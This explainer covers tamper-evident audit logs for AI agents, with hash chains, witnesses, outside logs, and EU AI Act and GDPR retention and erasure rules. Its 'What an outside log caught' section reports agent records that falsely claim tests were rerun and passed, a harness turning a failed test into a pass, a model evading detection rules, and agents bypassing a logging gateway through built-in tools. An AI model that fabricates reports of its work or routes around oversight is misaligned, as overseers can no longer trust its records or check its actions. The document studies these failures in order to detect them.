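An independent witness can compare the roots, checking that each new one continues from the last before countersigning it. *NovaFabric* traces the idea to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites. Its designers recognised that an operator could show different logs to different people, but left how to compare roots for later. Syta and colleagues then proposed that a group of witnesses countersign each checkpoint before anyone accepts it, and NovaFabric uses that method for its logs of agent runs. A draft for agent records, posted with the internet standards body IETF, also has witnesses publish their countersignatures where the log's operator can't control them.

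A witness needs only hashes and the number of events, so it learns almost nothing about the shop's customers and can't check whether any entry is true.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. The shop could get a free witness in a similar way, by putting its latest hash in a field that the payment service stores with each refund request. The service would then hold dated copies of the hashes without having agreed to act as a witness, and the accountant could ask the service for them.

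### Why a valid log can be incomplete

All of this protects events after they enter the log. Zhao proves that it can't show that every event entered the log.

Zhao begins with the claim to be checked. "A person approves every refund" is too vague, because it doesn't specify which rule, which period or which evidence. Before anyone looks at the records, the shop and its auditor should agree on the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed and who writes them, and a rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict can be that the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecidable.

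The proof assumes that the audited party writes and signs its own records. It may leave out actions but never invents them. Other record-keepers, such as a payment service, are outside its control and accurately record whatever passes through them. For the refund agent, the argument goes like this:

1. Imagine a March in which the agent paid 412 refunds, all with approval. The log lists all 412, and its chain, signatures and checkpoints are valid.
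2. Now imagine a March in which the agent also paid a 413th refund without approval, through a code path that writes nothing. The log still lists 412, with the same chain, signatures and checkpoints.
3. The claim is true of one March and false of the other.
4. An auditor who reads only the log sees identical evidence in both cases and must give the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second and "contradicted" in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable".

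Stronger cryptography can't help, because the two logs are identical. The assumption that the shop never invents entries favours the shop, and without it the auditor's task would be even harder.

An auditor can disprove the claim that every refund was approved by finding one refund on the payment service's statement that has no approval in a complete approval log, however many other records are missing. Supporting the claim takes much more, because the auditor needs evidence that would have revealed any unapproved refund.

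An approval log with a gap can't disprove the claim either. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an email has no matching approval, but the authorization server lost its log for that hour when the company moved its storage. The approval may have existed, so the verdict for that email is "undecidable", and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate failing.

Other evidence can help show that nothing bypassed the log. The most direct is an independent record of every payment. Numbering the entries also helps, but not if the harness numbers its own, because a refund it never logs uses up no number and leaves no gap. *HANSARD* (2026) instead places recorders at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, and each recorder numbers what passes through it. A missing entry then leaves a gap in the numbering, but only if the action passed through one of those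 points.

Agent Flight Recorder suggests running the gateway on hardware that can prove which program is running on it. An auditor could then check that the gateway ran an unmodified, published version of its code. The paper doesn't implement this, and it notes that an attacker might still steal the hardware's key or bypass the gateway.

### What an outside log caught

Zhao's proof concerns hypothetical records, but Zhao also cites an experiment with aider by Dai and colleagues, in which a hash chain exposed none of 28 false records and a log kept outside the harness exposed all of them.

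The outside log recorded activity at two points that a harness can't avoid. A proxy copied every request to the model and every reply, and a monitor recorded the programs that the agent started and the files it changed. After each run, software compared this log with aider's record to find omissions, which appeared only in the outside log, and inventions, which appeared only in aider's record.

In 14 of the runs, the invention was a claim that the agent had rerun the whole test suite and every test had passed. When the researchers asked a language model to describe these runs from aider's record, the model quoted the claim as the agent's own report in all 14.

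Careful reading was also a poor way to find altered records. In a separate test with 115 altered records, the model that best distinguished them from the originals flagged 49% of them, along with 5% of the originals. A panel of twenty people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

The 28 runs were an easy test, because the researchers knew what was false and used only one harness. In the original setup, aider could also have written to the outside log, since it inherited the database password. A repeat of the test with separate accounts and no network route except through the proxy gave the same result.

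They then did harder tests on 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, fixing the comparison rules before any records existed. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged no genuine text as invented. It also reported missing tool calls in 15 unaltered records, which SWE-agent had in fact dropped.

The rules need a list of exceptions for each harness, because harnesses add text of their own that never reaches the model. On an earlier set of 115 unaltered records, the comparison wrongly flagged 37 when it used only the exceptions that the researchers had listed in advance. After they added more exceptions, it wrongly flagged one. A company that used this method on its own agent should expect a similar period of false alarms.

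Someone who knows the rules can also look for a way around them. The researchers gave a model the rules and the outside log and asked it to slip one fabrication into each of 100 records. The rules caught all 65 fabrications with new wording but missed the other 35, which repeated a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the same record. With a one-line change, a stricter version of the rules caught all 50 attempts in the second half of the test, though the stricter version also flagged two of 21 genuine records from the coding agent Cline.

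In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before showing it to the model. The model traffic therefore contained the same false result as the record, and comparing the two did not reveal the change. The monitor had separately recorded that the test program exited with an error, which exposed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred.

The harness never sends the last tool result of each run back to the model, so the outside log holds only the program's exit code and not its output. The tasks were also short, all lasting seven minutes or less.

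Whoever runs the outside log could also falsify it. To check for this, the researchers compared the log with the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched exactly. For two other harnesses, which receive replies piece by piece, the provider had copies of only about three-quarters of the calls.

For the refund agent, an outside copy of the model traffic would show that the model proposed a $40 refund, but only the payment service's record would show that the money was sent.

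### Three designs for agent records

Halo is an open-source recorder that runs inside the agent's own process. Brian Kuan wrote it so that companies selling AI agents could show customers what the agents had done with their data. Halo links its records in a hash chain and can send the number of records and the latest hash to a witness. It stores hashes and redacted summaries of tool arguments, so the shop would have to keep the full refund request elsewhere.

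Halo's documentation claims that a chain held only by its operator proves that nobody edited or reordered the records, but it also says the operator could delete a bad day's records and re-seal the chain. A reader of Kuan's *Show HN* post on the forum Hacker News asked why someone who can re-seal the chain after a deletion couldn't do so after an edit. They could, so a chain proves integrity only to someone who holds a copy of its latest hash from before the change.

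A witness that holds a count and a hash can reveal that somebody removed records after the last checkpoint. It cannot reveal that the agent never recorded a refund, because the count and hash would still be correct for the log that exists. The documentation says that a witness provides completeness, but in the terms that Zhao and this account use, it provides integrity. Kuan points out that customers would notice a missed checkpoint, but this would reveal that the log had gone silent, not that one refund was missing.

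Kuan told Help Net Security that most of the project's adopters so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. The outlet's article, *Halo-record*, also reports plans to fund the project through a paid witness service. Customers would need a reason to trust that service, as with any other witness.

Agent Flight Recorder intercepts tool calls, chains them and builds a Merkle tree for every 100 events. It then combines the tree's root M_t with the previous batch's result:

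```
R_t = H(M_t, R_(t-1))
```

The system publishes only R_t and a pointer to the previous value on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers so that no single company can rewrite it. Recording an event took a median of about 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for plain logging, and each event used 512 bytes. The tests used mostly synthetic data, with 38 events from real coding-agent runs as a check.

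Anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network that runs on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The developers projected both figures from 100 transactions on a test network and from assumed fees, which vary widely.

Brömme (2026), in *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, describes a similar design but has not tested its speed or security. A separate controller numbers and hashes events, anchors important ones, such as approvals and payments, individually, and groups routine ones into batches. Brömme proposed the design partly in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which agents falsified some tool-call records. Brömme notes that anchoring protects only what the system captured before any tampering, and that a compromised logger could suppress a real message and anchor a harmless substitute.

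| Design | Who writes the record | Who holds the outside copy | What its developers measured | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halo | A recorder inside the agent's process | A witness chosen by the operator or customer | 125 software tests | That the recorder saw every action, and that the witness is independent |
| Agent Flight Recorder | A recorder that intercepts tool calls | A public blockchain, which holds only hashes | Speed, storage, cost and detection of four kinds of tampering | That every action passed through the recorder |
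| Brömme | A separate controller | A blockchain or another outside service | Nothing | That the controller captured what really happened |
| Dai and colleagues | The harness, with a second log written outside it | A public timestamping service and, for model calls, the provider | 28 of 28 false records, then 64 of 66 alterations | That no action avoided both monitoring points, and that whoever ran the monitor was honest |

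### Does a blockchain add anything?

The accountant needs a dated copy of the hash that the shop can't change, and everyone else needs to see the same hash. The shop can provide the dated copy by emailing the hash to the accountant or by using a timestamping service, which signs the hash together with the time. With either method, the shop could still prepare two logs and email or timestamp a hash for each, so people who don't talk to each other also need a witness or a public list of checkpoints.

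A blockchain provides such a public list without one company in charge. Agent Flight Recorder recommends using a blockchain only for disputes between parties that haven't agreed on a neutral third party in advance. For internal audits, it considers a hash chain on write-once storage enough. For two companies with an agreed auditor, it says a public log or a timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler, but it did not test these alternatives against the blockchain. Brömme likewise says the design would work with timestamps or a public log.

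Even with a blockchain, the reader must know beforehand which account belongs to the shop's recorder. Agent Flight Recorder relies on the operator to publish this separately. Otherwise, the shop could secretly anchor two different logs from two accounts and later produce whichever one suited it. Agreeing on a witness beforehand would be just as easy as agreeing on an account.

The order of an agent's actions has to come from sequence numbers in the log, because a blockchain doesn't establish it. Brömme explains that when several agents submit hashes at once, the order of the hashes on the chain can depend on fees and network delays.

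The shop and its accountant don't need a blockchain, because a daily email serves the same purpose. A blockchain could be worth $2.30 to two companies on different continents that share no auditor and whose agents trade with each other. It doesn't show whether the log is complete in either case.

### Applying the checks to both designs

A hash chain suits an event-sourced log, whose events are already in order and never change. It works equally well on logging added afterwards. Halo, for example, can import OpenTelemetry records into its chain. But a chain protects only the records that reach it. If the shop's tracing system first discards all but a sample of its traces, the chain will still be valid with most of them missing.

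Dai and colleagues' results suggest that a record's format matters little to an outside check. Aider writes a chat log, while the coding agent opencode stores events in a database. On records that the researchers hadn't used to write the rules, the check caught all 16 alterations to aider's records and 27 of 28 to opencode's.

Event sourcing makes some omissions harder, because the payment step requires a recorded approval, and an unrecorded payment leaves an intent in the log with no matching result. But a refund made outside the program is missing from both an event-sourced log and one added afterwards.

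If the shop copies its event-sourced log into a new format, every hash changes, and the old checkpoints will match only the original. The shop should put the original's final hash in the first event of the copy so that the accountant can follow the history from one to the other.

With either design, the accountant would check March's refunds in much the same way:

1. Agree with the shop on the policy, the period, the records and the rule for reaching a verdict.
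2. Get the checkpoints from whoever holds them, not from the shop.
3. Recompute the chain and compare it with the checkpoints.
4. Get the month's refunds directly from the payment service.
5. Look for refunds on the service's list that are missing from the log, and for refunds in the log that are missing from the list.
6. Check that each refund has an earlier approval for the same order and amount.
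7. Report anything that the records can't settle as undecided, and identify the missing record.

Step 6 is the weak point, because the payment service has no record of approvals. Under Zhao's model, an approval system counts as independent if another team in the same company runs it. That may satisfy a manager checking one department, but it won't satisfy an outsider who doubts the whole company. At a small shop, the same person may run the agent, the approval screen and the log. The shop could have an outside identity provider record each approval, with the order number and amount, before the gateway releases the money.

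Every additional record-keeper also holds another copy of somebody's data. Zhao recommends that an independent record contain only the fields needed to reach the verdict. For the shop's refunds, those fields would be the order number, amount, time, approver and run, but not the customer's message or photographs.

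## What must be kept, and what must be deletable?

Besides order numbers and amounts, the shop's log now holds customers' complaints and addresses, the text of emails, and the names of employees who approved refunds. Some laws require companies to keep records, and others to delete personal data. If the shop has customers in the EU, the main laws to check are the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

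### Logging duties in the AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events should help people spot risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let the organisations using it monitor its operation.

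Article 19 of the EU AI Act, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A provider is the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. A shop that built its own high-risk agent would be both. The minimum applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs with the documentation that financial law already requires.

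The Act lists required log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 states the purposes of logging but doesn't list what to record. None of the three articles requires a hash chain or event sourcing, so logging added afterwards can comply if it captures the relevant events.

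*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or from oversight that nobody exercised. In the refund example, the log shows that Okafor approved the payment but not whether the shop expected Okafor to look at the customer's photographs. The argument is plausible given Article 12's purposes, but regulators don't have to accept it.

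These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, moved their start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for standalone systems, listed by use in Annex III, and from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). It didn't change the wording of Articles 12, 19 and 26. The regulation gives late technical standards and late national authorities as reasons for the delay, but the new dates are fixed, so companies can't count on another extension if the standards are late again.

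A system already on the market when the high-risk duties take effect for its category is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The exemption may not last long for agents, because developers often replace the model or add tools. For AI systems embedded in products, the Commission can also limit some duties, including those in Articles 12 and 19, where product law protects people at least as well.

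### Agents outside these duties

Most AI systems are not high-risk, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the Annex III areas as including recruitment and managing workers, credit scoring, life and health insurance, education, biometrics, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration and the courts. An agent that only handles refunds fits none of these areas and isn't a safety component of a product, so the shop has no duty under the AI Act to log what it does. Coding agents and research assistants will often not be high-risk either.

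The answer depends on the purpose the provider describes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. Read literally, the draft could make the shop the deployer of a high-risk system if it bought a general-purpose agent, even if it used the agent only for refunds.

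A deployer can also become a provider. If the shop used its refund agent to rank job applicants, it would change the agent's purpose to a high-risk one and take on the provider's duties. Splitting the work among several agents wouldn't avoid those duties. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines assess cooperating agents as one system and exclude only separable parts that do procedural or preparatory work.

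The guidelines are a draft for consultation, and even a final version would not be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### A proposed format without a standard behind it

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agent logs. It is an Internet-Draft, a type of document that individuals can submit to the IETF for discussion. The "Standards Track" label on its first page is only the status Sharif intends, and the IETF's page for the first version lists it as an individual submission with no publication stream. Version 01, dated August 19, 2026, expires on February 19, 2027, and carries the usual notice that people should cite it only as work in progress.

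Every record in version 01 has twelve mandatory fields:

| Fields | What they would hold for the refund call |
|---|---|
| `record_id`, `parent_record_id`, `prev_hash` | A label for this record, the label of the one before it, and that record's hash |
| `timestamp` | The time, with its offset from Coordinated Universal Time |
| `agent_id`, `agent_version`, `session_id` | The agent, its software version and the run |
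| `action_type`, `action_detail` | "tool_call", with the tool's name and a hash of its arguments |
| `outcome` | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| `trust_level` | How strongly the agent has proved its identity, from L0 to L4 |
| `record_phase` | Whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action |

The model's name and any record of a person overriding the agent are optional. Sharif added `record_phase` in version 01 because a log written entirely afterwards can't show that a check came before the action. High-risk agents would have to write one record before moving money and another after, much like the intent and outcome events in the refund log. In the first record, "success" means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so anyone who counted successes without looking at the phase could count the same refund twice.

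An agent with logging added afterwards could use this format as easily as an event-sourced one. Sharif's draft allows either the agent or a separate gateway to write the records, and it doesn't require the agent to compute its state from them.

Companies should not use the draft as a guide to the law. It still gives August 2026 as the start date, although the postponement had taken effect three weeks earlier. It also wrongly places the six-month rule in Article 12 and cites an Article 12(2) requirement to follow recognised standards, which is not in the adopted text.

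Official standards are further behind. ISO/IEC 24970, on AI system logging, was still a draft in 2025. Sharif describes it as a standard on AI life-cycle processes, but this seems to be a mix-up with ISO/IEC 5338. Sharif also refers to prEN 18229-1, a draft European standard, as the "pr" indicates. A supplier that advertises conformity with a draft is describing a design choice, which may be sensible, but not compliance with an adopted standard.

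### When a customer asks for erasure

The GDPR lets a company keep data that identifies people only as long as its purposes require. People can ask the company to erase their data, for example when the company no longer needs it. The company can refuse to erase data that it needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. The amended AI Act leaves these rules in place, apart from narrow provisions on detecting bias and on supervised testing.

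The German data protection blog datenschutz-notizen describes the AI Act's six-month retention period as a legal baseline for deciding how long to keep logs. The shop can't rely on that baseline because its agent isn't high-risk. It needs other reasons to keep logs, such as bookkeeping or possible disputes, which justify keeping an amount and an approval for longer than a customer's photographs.

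Suppose the customer who bought order 1042 asks the shop to erase their data in January, before the accountant starts asking questions. The customer's message is in event 1 and the shop's email is in event 6 of the original seven-event log. If the shop deletes or edits either event, the hash chain breaks, and an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from tampering. If it also deletes the payment event, the function f will compute the wrong total.

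Logs added afterwards are easier to delete, because the agent can run without them. But the same message may be in the harness's log, a tracing platform, a security team's system and several backups, and the shop has to find every copy.

Sharif's answer is a tombstone, a record that replaces the erased one. It keeps the original's label, time and links, and it stores the original's hash so that the next record still has something to match. This has several weaknesses:

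- The draft's instructions for checking a chain don't mention tombstones. A program that followed them exactly would report a lawful erasure as tampering.
- Every tombstone has the outcome "success", so an erased refusal looks the same as an erased payment.
- The next record's hash covers the original and not the tombstone. Someone could therefore change the stated reason for the deletion without breaking the chain.

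### Keeping personal content out of the chain

The shop can avoid replacing records by keeping personal content out of the events from the start. Event 1 would then look like this:

```
{"stream": "order-1042", "seq": 1, "type": "MessageReceived",
 "time": "2026-11-12T14:05:48Z", "run": "r-88",
 "actor": "customer:7731",
 "data": {"content_ref": "c-90417", "digest": "b81f...3e"}}
```

The message is in a separate store under the label c-90417. The digest is a hash of the message, and the chain h_i = H(h_(i-1), i, e_i) covers the digest instead of the text, so deleting the message changes neither e_1 nor any hash computed from it. Rebuilding the order's state still works because f needs only the amounts and event types. The shop would also have to delete the link between customer 7731 and a real person, and remove any personal details from its projections and snapshots.

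Deleting the stored message doesn't remove it from old backups. The shop can encrypt each customer's content with a separate key and destroy the key when it has to erase the data. Every copy of the encrypted text then becomes unreadable, unless a backup holds the key. But if the shop accidentally loses the only copy of a key, it also loses evidence it should have kept. The GDPR doesn't mention destroying keys, so the shop should ask its lawyers whether a regulator would accept this as erasure.

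Either way, the shop can no longer replay the run, because the model's inputs contained the customer's message and have to be deleted too. In February the accountant could still establish that Okafor approved $40 and that the payment service returned reference rf-5520, but nobody at the shop could check whether the message held a hidden instruction. If a dispute is already under way, the shop should set aside the content it needs for the dispute before erasing the rest.

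### Erasure in aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a working example of a hash chain that survives erasure. aiAuthZ is a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Each user signs their messages with a secret key, and the gateway checks the signature. When the agent proposes a tool call, the gateway applies the permissions of whoever sent the latest verified message, permits or refuses the call, and adds a row to a hash-chained log.

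The row's hash covers the previous hash, the row's position, the decision and digests of the content. The content itself is in separate encrypted columns. When the retention period ends, the gateway empties those columns, marks the row as redacted and adds a new entry to the chain recording the redaction, but it never deletes a row.

| Part of the row | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
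| Position, previous hash, own hash | Present | Unchanged |
| Decision and reason | Present | Unchanged |
| Digests of the content | Present | Unchanged |
| Encrypted content | Present | Empty |

The chain still verifies because the hashes never covered the encrypted columns. So someone with database access could empty a row without recording a redaction, and the chain would still verify. An auditor should check that every empty row has a redaction entry.

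Kodathala calls the method crypto-erasure, but the gateway deletes the encrypted text and keeps the key. One master key protects all the sensitive data, so the operator can't destroy it to erase one customer's data without losing everyone's. The key would still decrypt the deleted text in an old backup, so Kodathala's claim that erased content becomes unrecoverable holds only if the operator deletes the backups too.

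Personal data may also end up in the part of the record that the gateway can't erase. The gateway records a reason with each decision, and one of Kodathala's examples is `path_denied:/etc/passwd`, which includes the file the agent asked for. If the reason for refusing an email took the same form, the customer's address would be in the permanent record. Developers should use reason codes that don't repeat the arguments.

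All 58 of Kodathala's software tests pass, including tests of erasure and of edits to the chain. The log still depends on an outside copy of the latest hash and on complete mediation, meaning that every sensitive action must go through the gateway. When Kodathala left the built-in tools of two agent programs switched on, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway, so the gateway logged nothing. By default, other software carries out the call after the gateway permits it, so a log row showing that a payment was permitted doesn't prove that the money moved.

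### Is it enough to log hashes?

Developers are often advised to log hashes instead of content. Sharif's draft requires this, and the library by Ojewale and colleagues works the same way.

A hash is useful when someone else has the content. If the customer still has the email that the shop sent, the accountant can hash it and compare the result with the hash in the log. The text has to match exactly, because one extra space gives a different hash.

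A hash can't show what the agent read if nobody kept the content. Sharif's sample log, for example, records a £500 transfer but stores only a hash of the payment's arguments, so a reader can't find out who received the money. The amount appears only in an optional field for estimated cost. Sharif says that anyone who needs the raw data must keep it in a separate system. That system is essential for an audit.

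Hashes also protect short data poorly, because a computer can try every possible value. Suppose the shop logs a hash of the order number and the refund amount. With 10,000 possible order numbers and 50,000 possible amounts up to $500, there are 500 million combinations. A computer that tries 5 million a second could try them all in 100 seconds. Trying every ten-digit phone number would take about half an hour. Guessing a long complaint is impractical unless the guesser already has a list of likely texts.

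The hashes in Sharif's sample log happen to show this. The one for the payment's arguments begins with d4735e3a, as does the SHA-256 hash of the character "2". Another begins like the hash of the word "test". They are placeholders, but anyone can identify them by hashing guesses. The draft's statement that nobody can reverse a hash to recover the content is therefore true only of content that nobody can guess. Sharif does tell companies to treat hashed personal data as covered by erasure requests, but recommends keeping a fingerprint of the erased content in the tombstone.

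The shop can fix this by hashing each item together with a long random number:

```
digest = H(r, content)
```

It keeps r beside the content and deletes both together. Before the deletion, an accountant with r and the content can check the digest. Afterwards, anyone trying to guess the content would also have to guess r, which is impossible in practice if r has 256 random bits. The log can't contain r, because the guesser could read it there. The drawback is that after the deletion, the customer can no longer use a saved copy of the message to prove what the agent received.

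Hashing each item with a fresh random number also prevents a reader from following one customer through the whole log. With plain hashes, the same email address gives the same hash every time, so a reader could do this without knowing the customer's name.

### Who may read the log

A log detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's work is an attractive target because it can contain everything the agent read, including customer records and any passwords or access keys in files or tool results. The best way to protect a key is to keep it out of the agent's reach. In aiAuthZ, the model's input contains a placeholder name instead of the key. The agent uses that name in its call, and the gateway inserts the real key only after permitting the call. The shop should also scan tool results for keys before storing them, and replace any key that reaches the log.

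Different readers need different parts:

| Data | Who can read it | When the shop deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Order, amount, approval, payment reference | Accountant, support managers | When bookkeeping and dispute periods end |
| Messages, photographs, emails, model inputs | An investigator, for a named run, with a second person's approval | After a much shorter period, or after a valid request |
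| Staff numbers and the names behind them | Accountant and personnel office | When the shop no longer needs to identify the approver |
| Payment keys | Nobody, because they stay in the gateway | Not applicable |

The staff entry is there because Okafor's name is personal data too. Sharif recommends logging a pseudonym or role for anyone who overrides an agent. The accountant could not tell from a role such as "support manager" who approved the refund, so the shop should log a staff number and keep the list of names elsewhere.

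The people who store the log don't need to read it. Sharif suggests keeping two copies and comparing them regularly. One is a searchable copy for daily work, and the other is an append-only copy that a different team or an outside auditor controls. If the append-only copy holds only events and digests, its keeper can check the chain without seeing any messages.

The shop should log each time a person or program opens the content store, with the reader's name, the run and the reason. If an investigator gives a run to a language model to summarise, the model's provider receives whatever personal data the run contains. To keep its customers' messages in-house, the shop could run its own model, as Hugging Face did in July.
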